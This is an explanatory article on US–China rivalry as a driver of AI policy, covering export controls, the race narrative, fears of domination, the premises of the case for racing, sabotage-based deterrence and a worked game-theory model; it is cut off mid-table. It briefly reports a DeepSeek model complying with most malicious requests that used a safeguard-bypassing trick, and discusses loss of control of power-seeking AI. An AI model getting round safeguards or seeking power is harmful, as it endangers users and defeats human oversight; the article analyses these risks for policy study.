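# US–China rivalry as a driver of AI policy, and the fear of being colonised

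## The rivalry, the race and the fear of being colonised: background

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2017, people in Washington have cited competition with China as a reason to build AI faster, restrict the sale of advanced chips and regulate the technology lightly. People disagree about whether the rivalry really is a reason to go faster, and about the part that fear plays in the reasoning, above all the fear of subjugation, in which the leading country would rule the other, coerce it or make it dependent.

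Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, believes that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small edge in one model would turn into military domination. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reject racing outright, arguing that the rival may win, the race may set off a war, or people may lose control of the AI they have hurried to build.

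Fear of subjugation changes how much risk seems worth taking. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. The three warn that officials who think that way about AI might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of it rather than lag behind. Someone who expects second place to cost some export revenue would not accept that risk. People who agree on the facts about chips and models can therefore still disagree about racing, because they disagree about what happens to the loser.

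### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, but the Trump administration has lately used "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. The Commerce Department's "super intelligence (SI) chips", for example, are the chips that run today's models. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to use the term "super intelligence", according to the White House statement in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

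The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach advanced AI first and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. Trump put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Some parts of the claim can be false even if others are true. Two countries can compete without any finish line, and a country that finishes first can lose its lead a year later. The full narrative holds only if the winner gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

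Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Export controls are the US rules that limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes how Chinese companies used this loophole to reach restricted chips remotely until November 2026. Companies short of chips can also turn to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Washington accuses China of copying American AI this way, and China denies it, according to *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (The Straits Times, 2026). Diffusion is the spread of AI use through an economy, or of one country's AI products through the world.

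A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose Washington cuts off chips to China because it fears Chinese military AI. Beijing sees an attempt to hold it down and puts more money into its own chips and military research. Washington takes the new spending as proof that it was right to worry, though neither side wanted a fight. During Trump's first term, *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, already called the dilemma between the two countries acute and warned that AI in weapons could push each side to nationalise its research and hide it. Rendall and colleagues write that AI adds a difficulty because nobody can count it the way inspectors count missiles, so two governments may form very different ideas of who is ahead.

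### Who decides

The White House sets the direction of US policy. The Commerce Department issues and enforces export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security, though it does not always write them. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November 2026 rule on renting chips, credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Congress passes laws, holds hearings and takes advice from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which it set up to monitor relations with China.

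US companies have their own interests, which differ. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build models and gain if a Chinese competitor runs short of compute, while Nvidia sells the chips and loses customers when export controls tighten.

The other side is the Chinese party-state, which is the Communist Party and the government it directs. It issues national plans for AI and enforces strict laws on AI content and data. Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba work within those plans and laws, and are also limited by a shortage of chips. Not all of them are pursuing AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers who compete in other ways, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because Beijing's policy steers them towards other goals. Rendall and colleagues likewise find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to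 superintelligence.

### How things stand, and how they got there

In early December 2026 the two governments are imposing restrictions and holding talks at the same time. The new US rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the week the rule took effect and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the best chip China may buy, that few Chinese orders have come in, and that American laboratories must keep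 their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The two countries have also agreed to a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026) from China's state news agency, Xinhua. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress the company broke no trade laws, in response to allegations that some $10 billion worth of restricted chips had reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military.

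The story usually begins with a board game. In March 2016 a Google system beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in front of more than 280 million viewers, most of them Chinese, and the technologist Kai-Fu Lee later spoke of an "artificial intelligence fever" in China. A national plan followed the next year. Washington's reaction to it, in the words of an American industry lobbyist whom Brookings quotes, was something close to "hysteria". The main dates since then:

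- **July 2017:** China publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims at global leadership by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines.
- **November 2024:** The Review Commission urges Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes *Winning the Race*, its AI action plan.
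- **December 2025:** Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China under conditions.
- **14 May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- **23–25 September 2026:** Xi visits Washington, and the two sides agree to the AI dialogue and incident channel.
- **19 November 2026:** The US rule on remote access to chips takes effect.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- **Early December 2026:** Huang testifies to Congress.

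### Three fears

Writers on the rivalry often run together three fears that belong to different people.

China fears a repeat of what the Chinese call the century of humiliation, the period between the First Opium War (1839–42) and 1949 when foreign powers defeated and occupied China and exacted concessions from it. The lesson, as a political maxim puts it, is that those who fall behind get beaten. This memory is one possible source of Chinese AI policy among several. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, places that policy in a longer history of treating science as a main driver of development and state-building. A government with that habit might well invest heavily in AI even without an American rival. The fear does affect how Chinese commentators interpret US policy. In Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), Chinese experts said that American calls to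 slow AI down and American calls to press on are both meant to contain China and preserve US "technological hegemony". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own reasons to print this, so the article is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe in private.

Americans have no comparable memory; they fear a future in which Beijing runs the world. In the milder form of this fear, which Brookings recorded during Trump's first term, China would set the world's technical standards through its overseas infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative, and sell its surveillance methods to rulers who want tighter control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in 2024. He called for the United States to compete fiercely, partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last.

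Other countries have to think about becoming dependent on either power. The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that Washington and Beijing are building "AI empires", which can make other countries rely on them without alliances or force. Huxiu published the essay in Chinese as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), with an editors' note objecting that calling China an "empire" reflects Western ideological bias. In practice, many governments have to decide whose technology to adopt. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) presents this as a choice between Washington's market-driven approach and Beijing's open-source one, and CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that both powers are courting Southeast Asia.

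The November chip rule shows how other countries can depend on US decisions for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, out of concern that chips sent there might end up in China, and exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters. A Malaysian company that wants advanced chips for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur may now need the US government's permission, while for an American company in the same city, a report may be enough.

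Distinguishing the fears prevents some bad inferences. A Chinese official's fear of a second Opium War is not evidence that the official wants to rule America. An American plan for "global AI dominance", a phrase Rendall and colleagues quote from the Trump administration, may be intended as entirely defensive and still look in Beijing like the return of the old colonial threat.

"Fear of domination" is a convenient umbrella term for the fear of being ruled, coerced or made dependent by a technologically superior power, and being colonised is its strongest form. American texts seldom mention colonisation and instead refer to dominance, dependence or survival, which are all different claims. The United States could depend on Chinese models and still have an elected government in Washington, which it could not have if it were colonised. Reporting a warning about dependence as a warning about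 colonisation therefore exaggerates the fear, so the original word should stand.

### Cause and justification

Rivalry with China causes a policy if the policy would have been different without the rivalry. It is a justification if officials or companies give it as their reason, whatever their actual motive. It can be both, and a justification can be sincere.

When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rivalry is clearly his justification for light regulation, but the remark isn't enough to show that it is the cause. He might have accepted guardrails on AI if China had been far behind, but he dislikes regulation in most industries and might have opposed them anyway.

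Some scholars suspect that the facts do not support the justification. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think that some of these actors probably believe the story and that others may be inflating the threat on purpose, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. But even if the story is inflated, officials who hear it for long enough may act on it, and China may then feel compelled to race in earnest.

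No single kind of evidence cleanly separates cause from justification. A formal model lets an analyst work out whether two states would race if they valued winning, losing and safety in a certain way, but those values are assumptions, and real officials may hold others. In laboratory experiments, researchers can randomly put some people ahead and others behind and see who takes more risks, which is impossible with historical cases. However, volunteers playing for small stakes are in a very different position from a National Security Council. For older episodes, such as the American reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, historians can use archives to compare what leaders said in public with what they wrote in private. But there are few such episodes, and writers tend to choose the ones that support their argument.

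Studies of speeches, company filings and news reports are the best evidence of how people use China to justify AI policy, because they record who invoked China, when and in what words. They are weak evidence of what caused a policy, since a speaker picks the reason most likely to persuade the audience. Opinion surveys are similarly limited. A survey experiment may show that mentioning China makes voters keener on fast development, but not that voters' opinions had any effect on the export rules. Measurements of capability help show whether the fear is well founded, but not whether it influences anyone, because officials act on the gap they believe exists.

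Governments' actions are the best evidence of whether rivalry drives their AI policy, particularly where another motive would lead them to do the opposite. Rendall and colleagues read the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a government in a race. A defender of the sales could answer that the Commerce Department says it wants the whole world to adopt American technology, and that selling chips to a rival keeps the rival a customer. The motive for the November rule is just as unclear. Rivalry explains why Washington would want to close the renting loophole, but not why it did so in that particular week, when the Nvidia allegations were widely reported and lawyers were predicting intense scrutiny from Congress.

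## The case for racing, premise by premise

The argument that the United States should race China to advanced AI needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage.
2. China will seek that advantage.
3. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
4. Racing makes an American lead more likely.
5. The better chance of an American lead is worth the danger that racing adds.

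Advocates of racing seldom set out their premises one by one. Mateusz, who analysed the argument at the research group Convergence Analysis, complains that people debate the conclusion and leave most of the premises in the background. It helps to treat the premises separately because someone can reject one and keep the others. For example, a person who doubts that AI can enable one country to dominate others may still want the United States to have the better AI industry, but has much less reason to take unusual risks for it.

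Three American texts contain most of the case. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, appeared in June 2024. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October and proposed an "entente" of democracies. Mateusz credits these two essays with doing the most to spread the idea of a race for domination. Anthropic's *2028*, released in May 2026, asks Washington for specific measures and sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead over China by 2028.

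### 1. Advanced AI can give a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's definition requires an advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination", so a stronger army or a richer economy is not enough.

Aschenbrenner argues that faster research would meet that bar. Once AI can do a scientist's job, he says, a country could run billions of automated researchers day and night and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead does in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

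Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could amount to decades of technological progress. This depends on AI compressing a century of progress into a decade, so that a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years at the ordinary pace of research, rather than just two or three.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome them. He predicts that better sensors would find submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is less certain. He suggests that AI might also manipulate the people who run nuclear weapons, or that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda with no clear moment to retaliate. He grants that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes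 are too high to rely on that. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports a blunter comparison from June 2026, which likens a country without AI facing one that has it to medieval swordsmen facing Marines.

China, however, also has AI, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) bases its objection on this point. It pictures AI capability as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Domination may therefore require a long lead, and a rival has several ways to keep the lead short. It can steal the model, because AI companies are at about step two or three on a five-step security scale, and only the top step would stop a determined and well-resourced state. It can distil the model through the same service that ordinary customers use. If desperate, it can sabotage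 or bomb the data centres.

The American nuclear monopoly is the obvious precedent. It lasted only from 1945 to the first Soviet test in 1949, and Mateusz notes that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki prompted the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. Even during those four years, the United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union. Advocates of racing reply, with good reason, that an atomic bomb does not help its owner design the next one, whereas each generation of AI can help build its successor. Amodei therefore fears a "runaway advantage" that a follower may struggle to overcome. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether AI-run research widens the gap faster than theft and copying narrow it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a runaway lead might belong to nobody, because people are most likely to lose control of AI systems when AI-driven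 research is moving very fast.

Mateusz raises a different doubt, about whether superior force can secure obedience. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to install the governments it wanted. Modern states have not even established contact with the stone-age inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, though Mateusz partly concedes that this is a weak example, because nobody has much to gain there. A winner could presumably kill everyone who resisted, but the advocates of racing want American values to prevail with no more harm than Americans would tolerate. A winner with fewer scruples would need a smaller advantage. This is a problem for a plan in which the more scrupulous side is supposed to win, although it also gives that side more reason to worry about losing.

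The first premise may hold if AI research accelerates as sharply as Aschenbrenner expects and the United States keeps its secrets. A lead of a year or two could then be decisive, but with slower progress or worse security it probably would not be.

### 2. China will seek it

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American companies had bet far more on AI than China had, and that the serious contest would begin if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "wakes up to AGI". He saw a clear path for China to compete after that. It could steal algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories and build more power stations than the United States, having added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He compared China with Google, which looked far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later.

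By May 2026 Anthropic no longer qualified its claim with an "if". It calls the Party "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, and cites tens of billions of dollars of state spending on AI and chips and the Chinese military's hope that AI will help it surpass American forces. That is decent evidence that Beijing wants a strong AI industry and a modern army, but the premise also requires that Beijing wants AI that would let it dominate the world. In early 2025 Mateusz found that AI was one of many Party priorities, and that most of the interest was in particular applications. He also repeats a complaint by the journalist Garrison Lovely that the Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project without citing evidence that China meant to use AGI for a decisive advantage. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found no clear public sign of such a plan.

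Advocates can instead argue that even if China does not want domination today, it could change its mind and catch up quickly, as Google did. This weaker premise is hard to refute, and a prudent government would plan for it. But it supports a more careful policy than an all-out race, because if China has not yet decided to race, Washington could provoke it into doing so.

### 3. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one

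Fear of domination enters the argument here, in the descriptions of life under the winner.

| | If China leads or draws level | If the United States and its allies lead |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | The Party can impose its will abroad. At home, robot police and an obedient robot army end the risk of coups and revolts. | Washington promises not to interfere in China's affairs and shares AI's peaceful benefits. In return China accepts safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. |
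| Amodei (2024) | Autocracies may overpower the democracies and commit worse abuses against their own people. | Countries that support the democracies share the benefits. The coalition isolates its worst adversaries until they give up competing. |
| Anthropic (2026) | China stays a few months behind but puts AI to use faster. Its hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure, and its cheap AI gives it influence over poorer countries. | American AI is the "backbone of the global economy". Chinese companies sell to a few autocracies, and Washington has more leverage over Beijing. |

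The outcomes in the middle column differ widely. Aschenbrenner fears conquest and permanent rule. He imagines biological weapons that spare only Han Chinese, though he also says he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly. Amodei warned in January 2026 of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" or, failing that, a world split into blocs that each repress their own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The bad scenario in Anthropic's 2028 paper is much milder. Nobody occupies the United States and China is not even ahead, so the paper does not share Aschenbrenner's fear of colonisation.

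The case against the Party rests partly on what it already does. Anthropic and Amodei both point to the repression of the Uyghurs, in which the state uses facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. They say AI could make such repression worse because a dictator today needs people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and machines could replace the people who refuse. Aschenbrenner adds that he doesn't want any one party to win permanently, because he is unsure which values are right and a free society can correct its mistakes.

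But Amodei also says that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the "default outcome" inside China. If so, an American lead would not by itself save people in China from it. The lead would mainly affect people elsewhere, and how much it affected them would again depend on the first premise.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that repression would spread with Chinese technology. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he calls it a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian rule around the world. Americans once expected the internet to bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran, and it did not. Ding thinks the belief that Chinese AI would turn democracies into dictatorships repeats that mistake in reverse. His argument does not cover governments that already want to spy on their people, and Anthropic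 says Chinese exports have helped such governments stifle dissent.

The premise also assumes that an American lead would stay in democratic hands, which it might not. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Amodei largely agrees. In his 2026 list of those who might misuse AI to seize power, the CCP comes first, democracies second, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He wants outright bans on using AI for mass domestic surveillance and propaganda. Someone can accept all this and still think China is the greater danger, as he does. But the premise then depends on American institutions continuing to work well under the same technology, even as the country rushes to develop it.

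To Beijing, the right-hand column doesn't look like freedom, because a foreign coalition withholds technology from China, surrounds it with the coalition's partners and uses superior force to set the terms on which China can have the benefits. Amodei hopefully calls the result an "eternal 1991", but a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed is very unlikely to reassure the Chinese Communist Party.

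### 4. Racing makes an American lead more likely

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as involving two priorities: avoiding anything that slows one's own AI development, and slowing the competitor's. It is possible to pursue one without the other, and the evidence for them differs.

Under Amodei's entente plan, democracies would secure their chip supply, build quickly and block their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. They would use AI for military superiority, the "stick", and offer its benefits to countries that joined them, the "carrot". He likened the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. In June 2026 he was still proposing a coalition that would share supplies and tighten export controls, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai.

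Anthropic's 2028 paper is mostly about slowing China. It put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more and argued that Chinese companies stayed so close only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If those routes were closed, it says, the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028, so that a breakthrough American model of that year would have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030. Compute would drive this growth, because a company with more chips can run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and those get more out of each chip. Washington has since acted on one of the paper's requests with its November 2026 rule on renting chips.

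Ding compares the paper to religious dogma and lists seven assumptions that he thinks it never questions. The most important ones are about timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and the date is now 2028; Ding jokes that AGI is always two years away. He also argues that countries will take a long time to put powerful AI to use once it arrives. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military capability within "weeks, not years", but Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies and found that their effects took decades. Electricity changed armies slowly, and mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

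If he is right, export controls look different. Their benefits come early, while China is short of chips. The drawback comes later, as China builds a chip industry that future controls cannot affect. A country can ignore that drawback if it expects AI to decide the balance of power by 2028, but not if it expects this to happen in the late 2030s.

Ding's point about dates is not very strong, because a forecast that slips by a year or so may still be roughly right. His point about use is better, but it applies more to armies than to software companies. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. Software companies can evidently adopt AI within weeks, and so can hackers. Armies take longer because they must buy equipment, train people and change how they fight.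 Adopting AI creates extra work even in software. Ding describes an OpenAI team that built a product entirely with AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results.

He also disputes the claim that China would make better use of equally good AI. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong suppliers such as Alibaba. If the United States is better at using technology, it could manage with a smaller lead in models.

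Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if the US races, China is more likely to race too, because Beijing will be persuaded that it must do so to avoid domination. Game theorists represent the choice as a table of payoffs, and the result depends on what each side believes about the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

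The fourth premise is stronger for chip controls than for faster development at home. Controls deny China something it cannot quickly replace, even if they also make it try harder. Cutting safety rules at home has no such effect on China. The 2028 paper doesn't recommend it, and warns that a close race would make governments reluctant to regulate. Officials who cite the Chinese threat as a reason for light regulation are therefore making a separate argument, which needs its own evidence.

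### 5. The added danger is worth it

Advocates of racing claim that a lead makes AI safer. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two months ahead would have to rush, while a country two years ahead could, for example, stop for six months during an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) to make sure that it can trust its systems. Anthropic similarly argues that a close race would push companies to skip tests before release. It also thinks Chinese companies take less care. By its account, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

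Aschenbrenner considers a treaty "fanciful". He says the arms control agreements of the 1980s worked because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence were enough to dominate the other side, a country could gain that lead by cheating. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win, because China would then have no better option than to accept.

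Rendall and colleagues reply that the race brings three risks:

- **Being overtaken.** At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. A United States that provoked China into an all-out effort and then lost would be worse off than if it had never tried.
- **War.** Automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and each side may misjudge who is stronger. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage also has a reason to attack first. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which Washington and Beijing could already fight over.
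- **Losing control of AI.** Building powerful AI without much regard for safety is quicker than building it safely, so a race rewards whoever takes less care. In a 2023 survey that the three cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

Aschenbrenner doesn't deny the second risk. He writes that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", and that the final stage of the race could take place during a world war. His answer to the third is the safety margin, which the two sides disagree about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers get half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They add that a test showing a model to be unsafe is of little use to a country that is unwilling to stop.

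A lead helps with safety only if the leader uses it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, given how little concern it has shown about whether superintelligence would do what people want. A two-year lead over China would also not stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from racing one another. Ding is likewise unconvinced that a large American lead would produce safer AI, and cites a formal model in which the effect of extra competitors depends on how capable they are. The 2028 paper does not say who would order the pause, or on what evidence.

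The case for racing then depends on how bad Chinese domination would be. Suppose, for illustration, that racing lowers the chance of Chinese domination by five percentage points and raises the chance of losing control of AI by two. Racing is worthwhile only if domination would be more than two-fifths as bad as losing control. Somebody who thinks Chinese rule would be terrible but temporary, perhaps a tenth as bad as human extinction, should oppose racing, while somebody who expects a permanent dictatorship may think it nearly as bad as extinction and support racing.

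Amodei's appeal to high stakes, which he makes about nuclear deterrence, is also an argument against racing. If a small chance of permanent tyranny justifies great effort to stay ahead, a small chance of extinction justifies great effort to slow down. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's strategy is bad for American security, whatever one's ethics. Mateusz quotes a reply to the strategy in which the contest is a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either crosses the finish line. That conclusion follows if nobody knows how to control superintelligence by the time someone builds it. If control turns out to be easier, winning could still be worth something.

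### Winning as worldwide use of American technology

Many people in Washington instead take winning to mean that the world runs on American chips, cloud services and models. The Trump administration's action plan calls for "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", which includes everything from the chips up to the finished product. A country can gain customers one year and lose them the next, as in aircraft or telephones.

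The two meanings of winning give opposite answers about selling chips to China. If winning means building the most capable AI first, each advanced chip that Nvidia sells to a Chinese company helps China. If it means worldwide use of American technology, the sale is a small victory, since it earns money for an American company and keeps a Chinese customer on that technology. Amodei rejects the second view, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

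The effect of safety rules also depends on the kind of race. A six-month delay for testing might mean losing the race to superintelligence, if there is such a race. In a contest for customers, it means losing some sales, and buyers may even prefer a supplier whose products they can trust. Someone who believes only in the contest for customers therefore can't use the urgency of a race to superintelligence as a reason to oppose regulation.

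Anthropic tries to hold both views. It says in its paper that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a lasting competition on four fronts: the capability of models, their use at home, their sale abroad and political stability during the economic changes AI will bring. It ranks capability first, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by using them faster and selling them cheaply. It wants American AI sold almost everywhere except China. It also argues against selling chips to China for the sake of market share. In its second scenario, Chinese companies run on American chips at home, which frees Huawei's older chips for export to the countries Washington hopes to win as customers.

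Ding thinks separate American and Chinese stacks are unrealistic in any case. The American company Perplexity, for example, has let its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

For other countries, an American victory of this kind could mean dependence. Oman Observer's *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* interprets Washington's use of export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable model as a warning to every other country that if their economies come to rely on American AI, the US government will hold the "on-off switch". It also describes "Europe 2031", a scenario by European researchers and investors in which the European Union has to choose between vassalage to the United States and to China, though it adds that this may be too alarmist. Still, "vassalage" is closer to the language of colonisation than most of what Americans write about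 China, and the scenario applies it to both powers.

### Sabotage in place of a race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that superintelligence could bring domination and propose to deter anyone from trying to build it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases, so they would threaten to sabotage it, perhaps with cyberattacks. If the threat is believable, no state tries to build superintelligence.

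In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against critics. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage, so states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. The proposal adds measures to make those threats stabilising.

The serious objection is that the threat may be neither effective nor believable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would work. Missiles could destroy a data centre, but the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine one of them starting a war over what looks like harmless computing. A bid for superintelligence is harder to recognise than a missile launch, because until very late it may look like a company training its next product. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might take the risk if its rival's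 AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But if the threat becomes believable only then, there is very little time for anyone to back down.

If sabotage works, the United States cannot count on keeping a lead long enough to use it, and China would try to destroy Aschenbrenner's two-year margin. Aschenbrenner foresees this, and wants Washington to offer its deal early enough to avoid a "last-ditch" attack. But China would have to believe an offer from a country that was about to gain the power to break its word.

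## Formal models of a race between two states

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game theorist assigns each player a payoff for every combination of moves and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could raise its own payoff by changing only its own move.

People who model the AI race mostly disagree about which of two games the United States and China are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to do the same, and races otherwise, so there are two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which neither does. Reassurance can therefore prevent a race in a trust dilemma, but not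 in a prisoner's dilemma, where a government would race even if it were certain its rival would pause.

### A worked game

The game below is only an illustration, with arbitrary numbers. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If both pause, they stay level and each gets 0. If one races alone, a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, happens with probability p1, and each state loses C. Otherwise, the racer gains W from leading alone, and the other state loses D from living under its rival's domination. If both race, the probability of catastrophe rises to p2, and if none happens, they stay level and each gets 0.

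Suppose a state expects its rival to race. Racing as well gives it −p2·C. Pausing gives it −p1·C − (1 − p1)D, because the rival may still cause a catastrophe and will otherwise dominate. Racing is the better reply when

(p2 − p1)C < (1 − p1)D.

The left side is the harm from the extra danger that a second racer adds, and the right side is the domination that this racer escapes.

Now suppose the state expects its rival to pause. Pausing gives it 0 and racing gives it (1 − p1)W − p1·C, so racing is the better reply when

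(1 − p1)W > p1·C.

D doesn't appear here because a state whose rival has stopped doesn't have to fear being dominated. Its only possible reason to race is the gain from leading.

With p1 = 0.1, p2 = 0.2 and C = 100, the payoffs to each state are:

| Loss from domination and gain from leading | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 20, W = 20 | 0 | 8 | −28 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
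| D = 20, W = 5 | 0 | −5.5 | −28 | −20 | Trust dilemma |
| D = 10, W = 5 | 0 | −5.5 | −19 | −20 | Pausing is always best |

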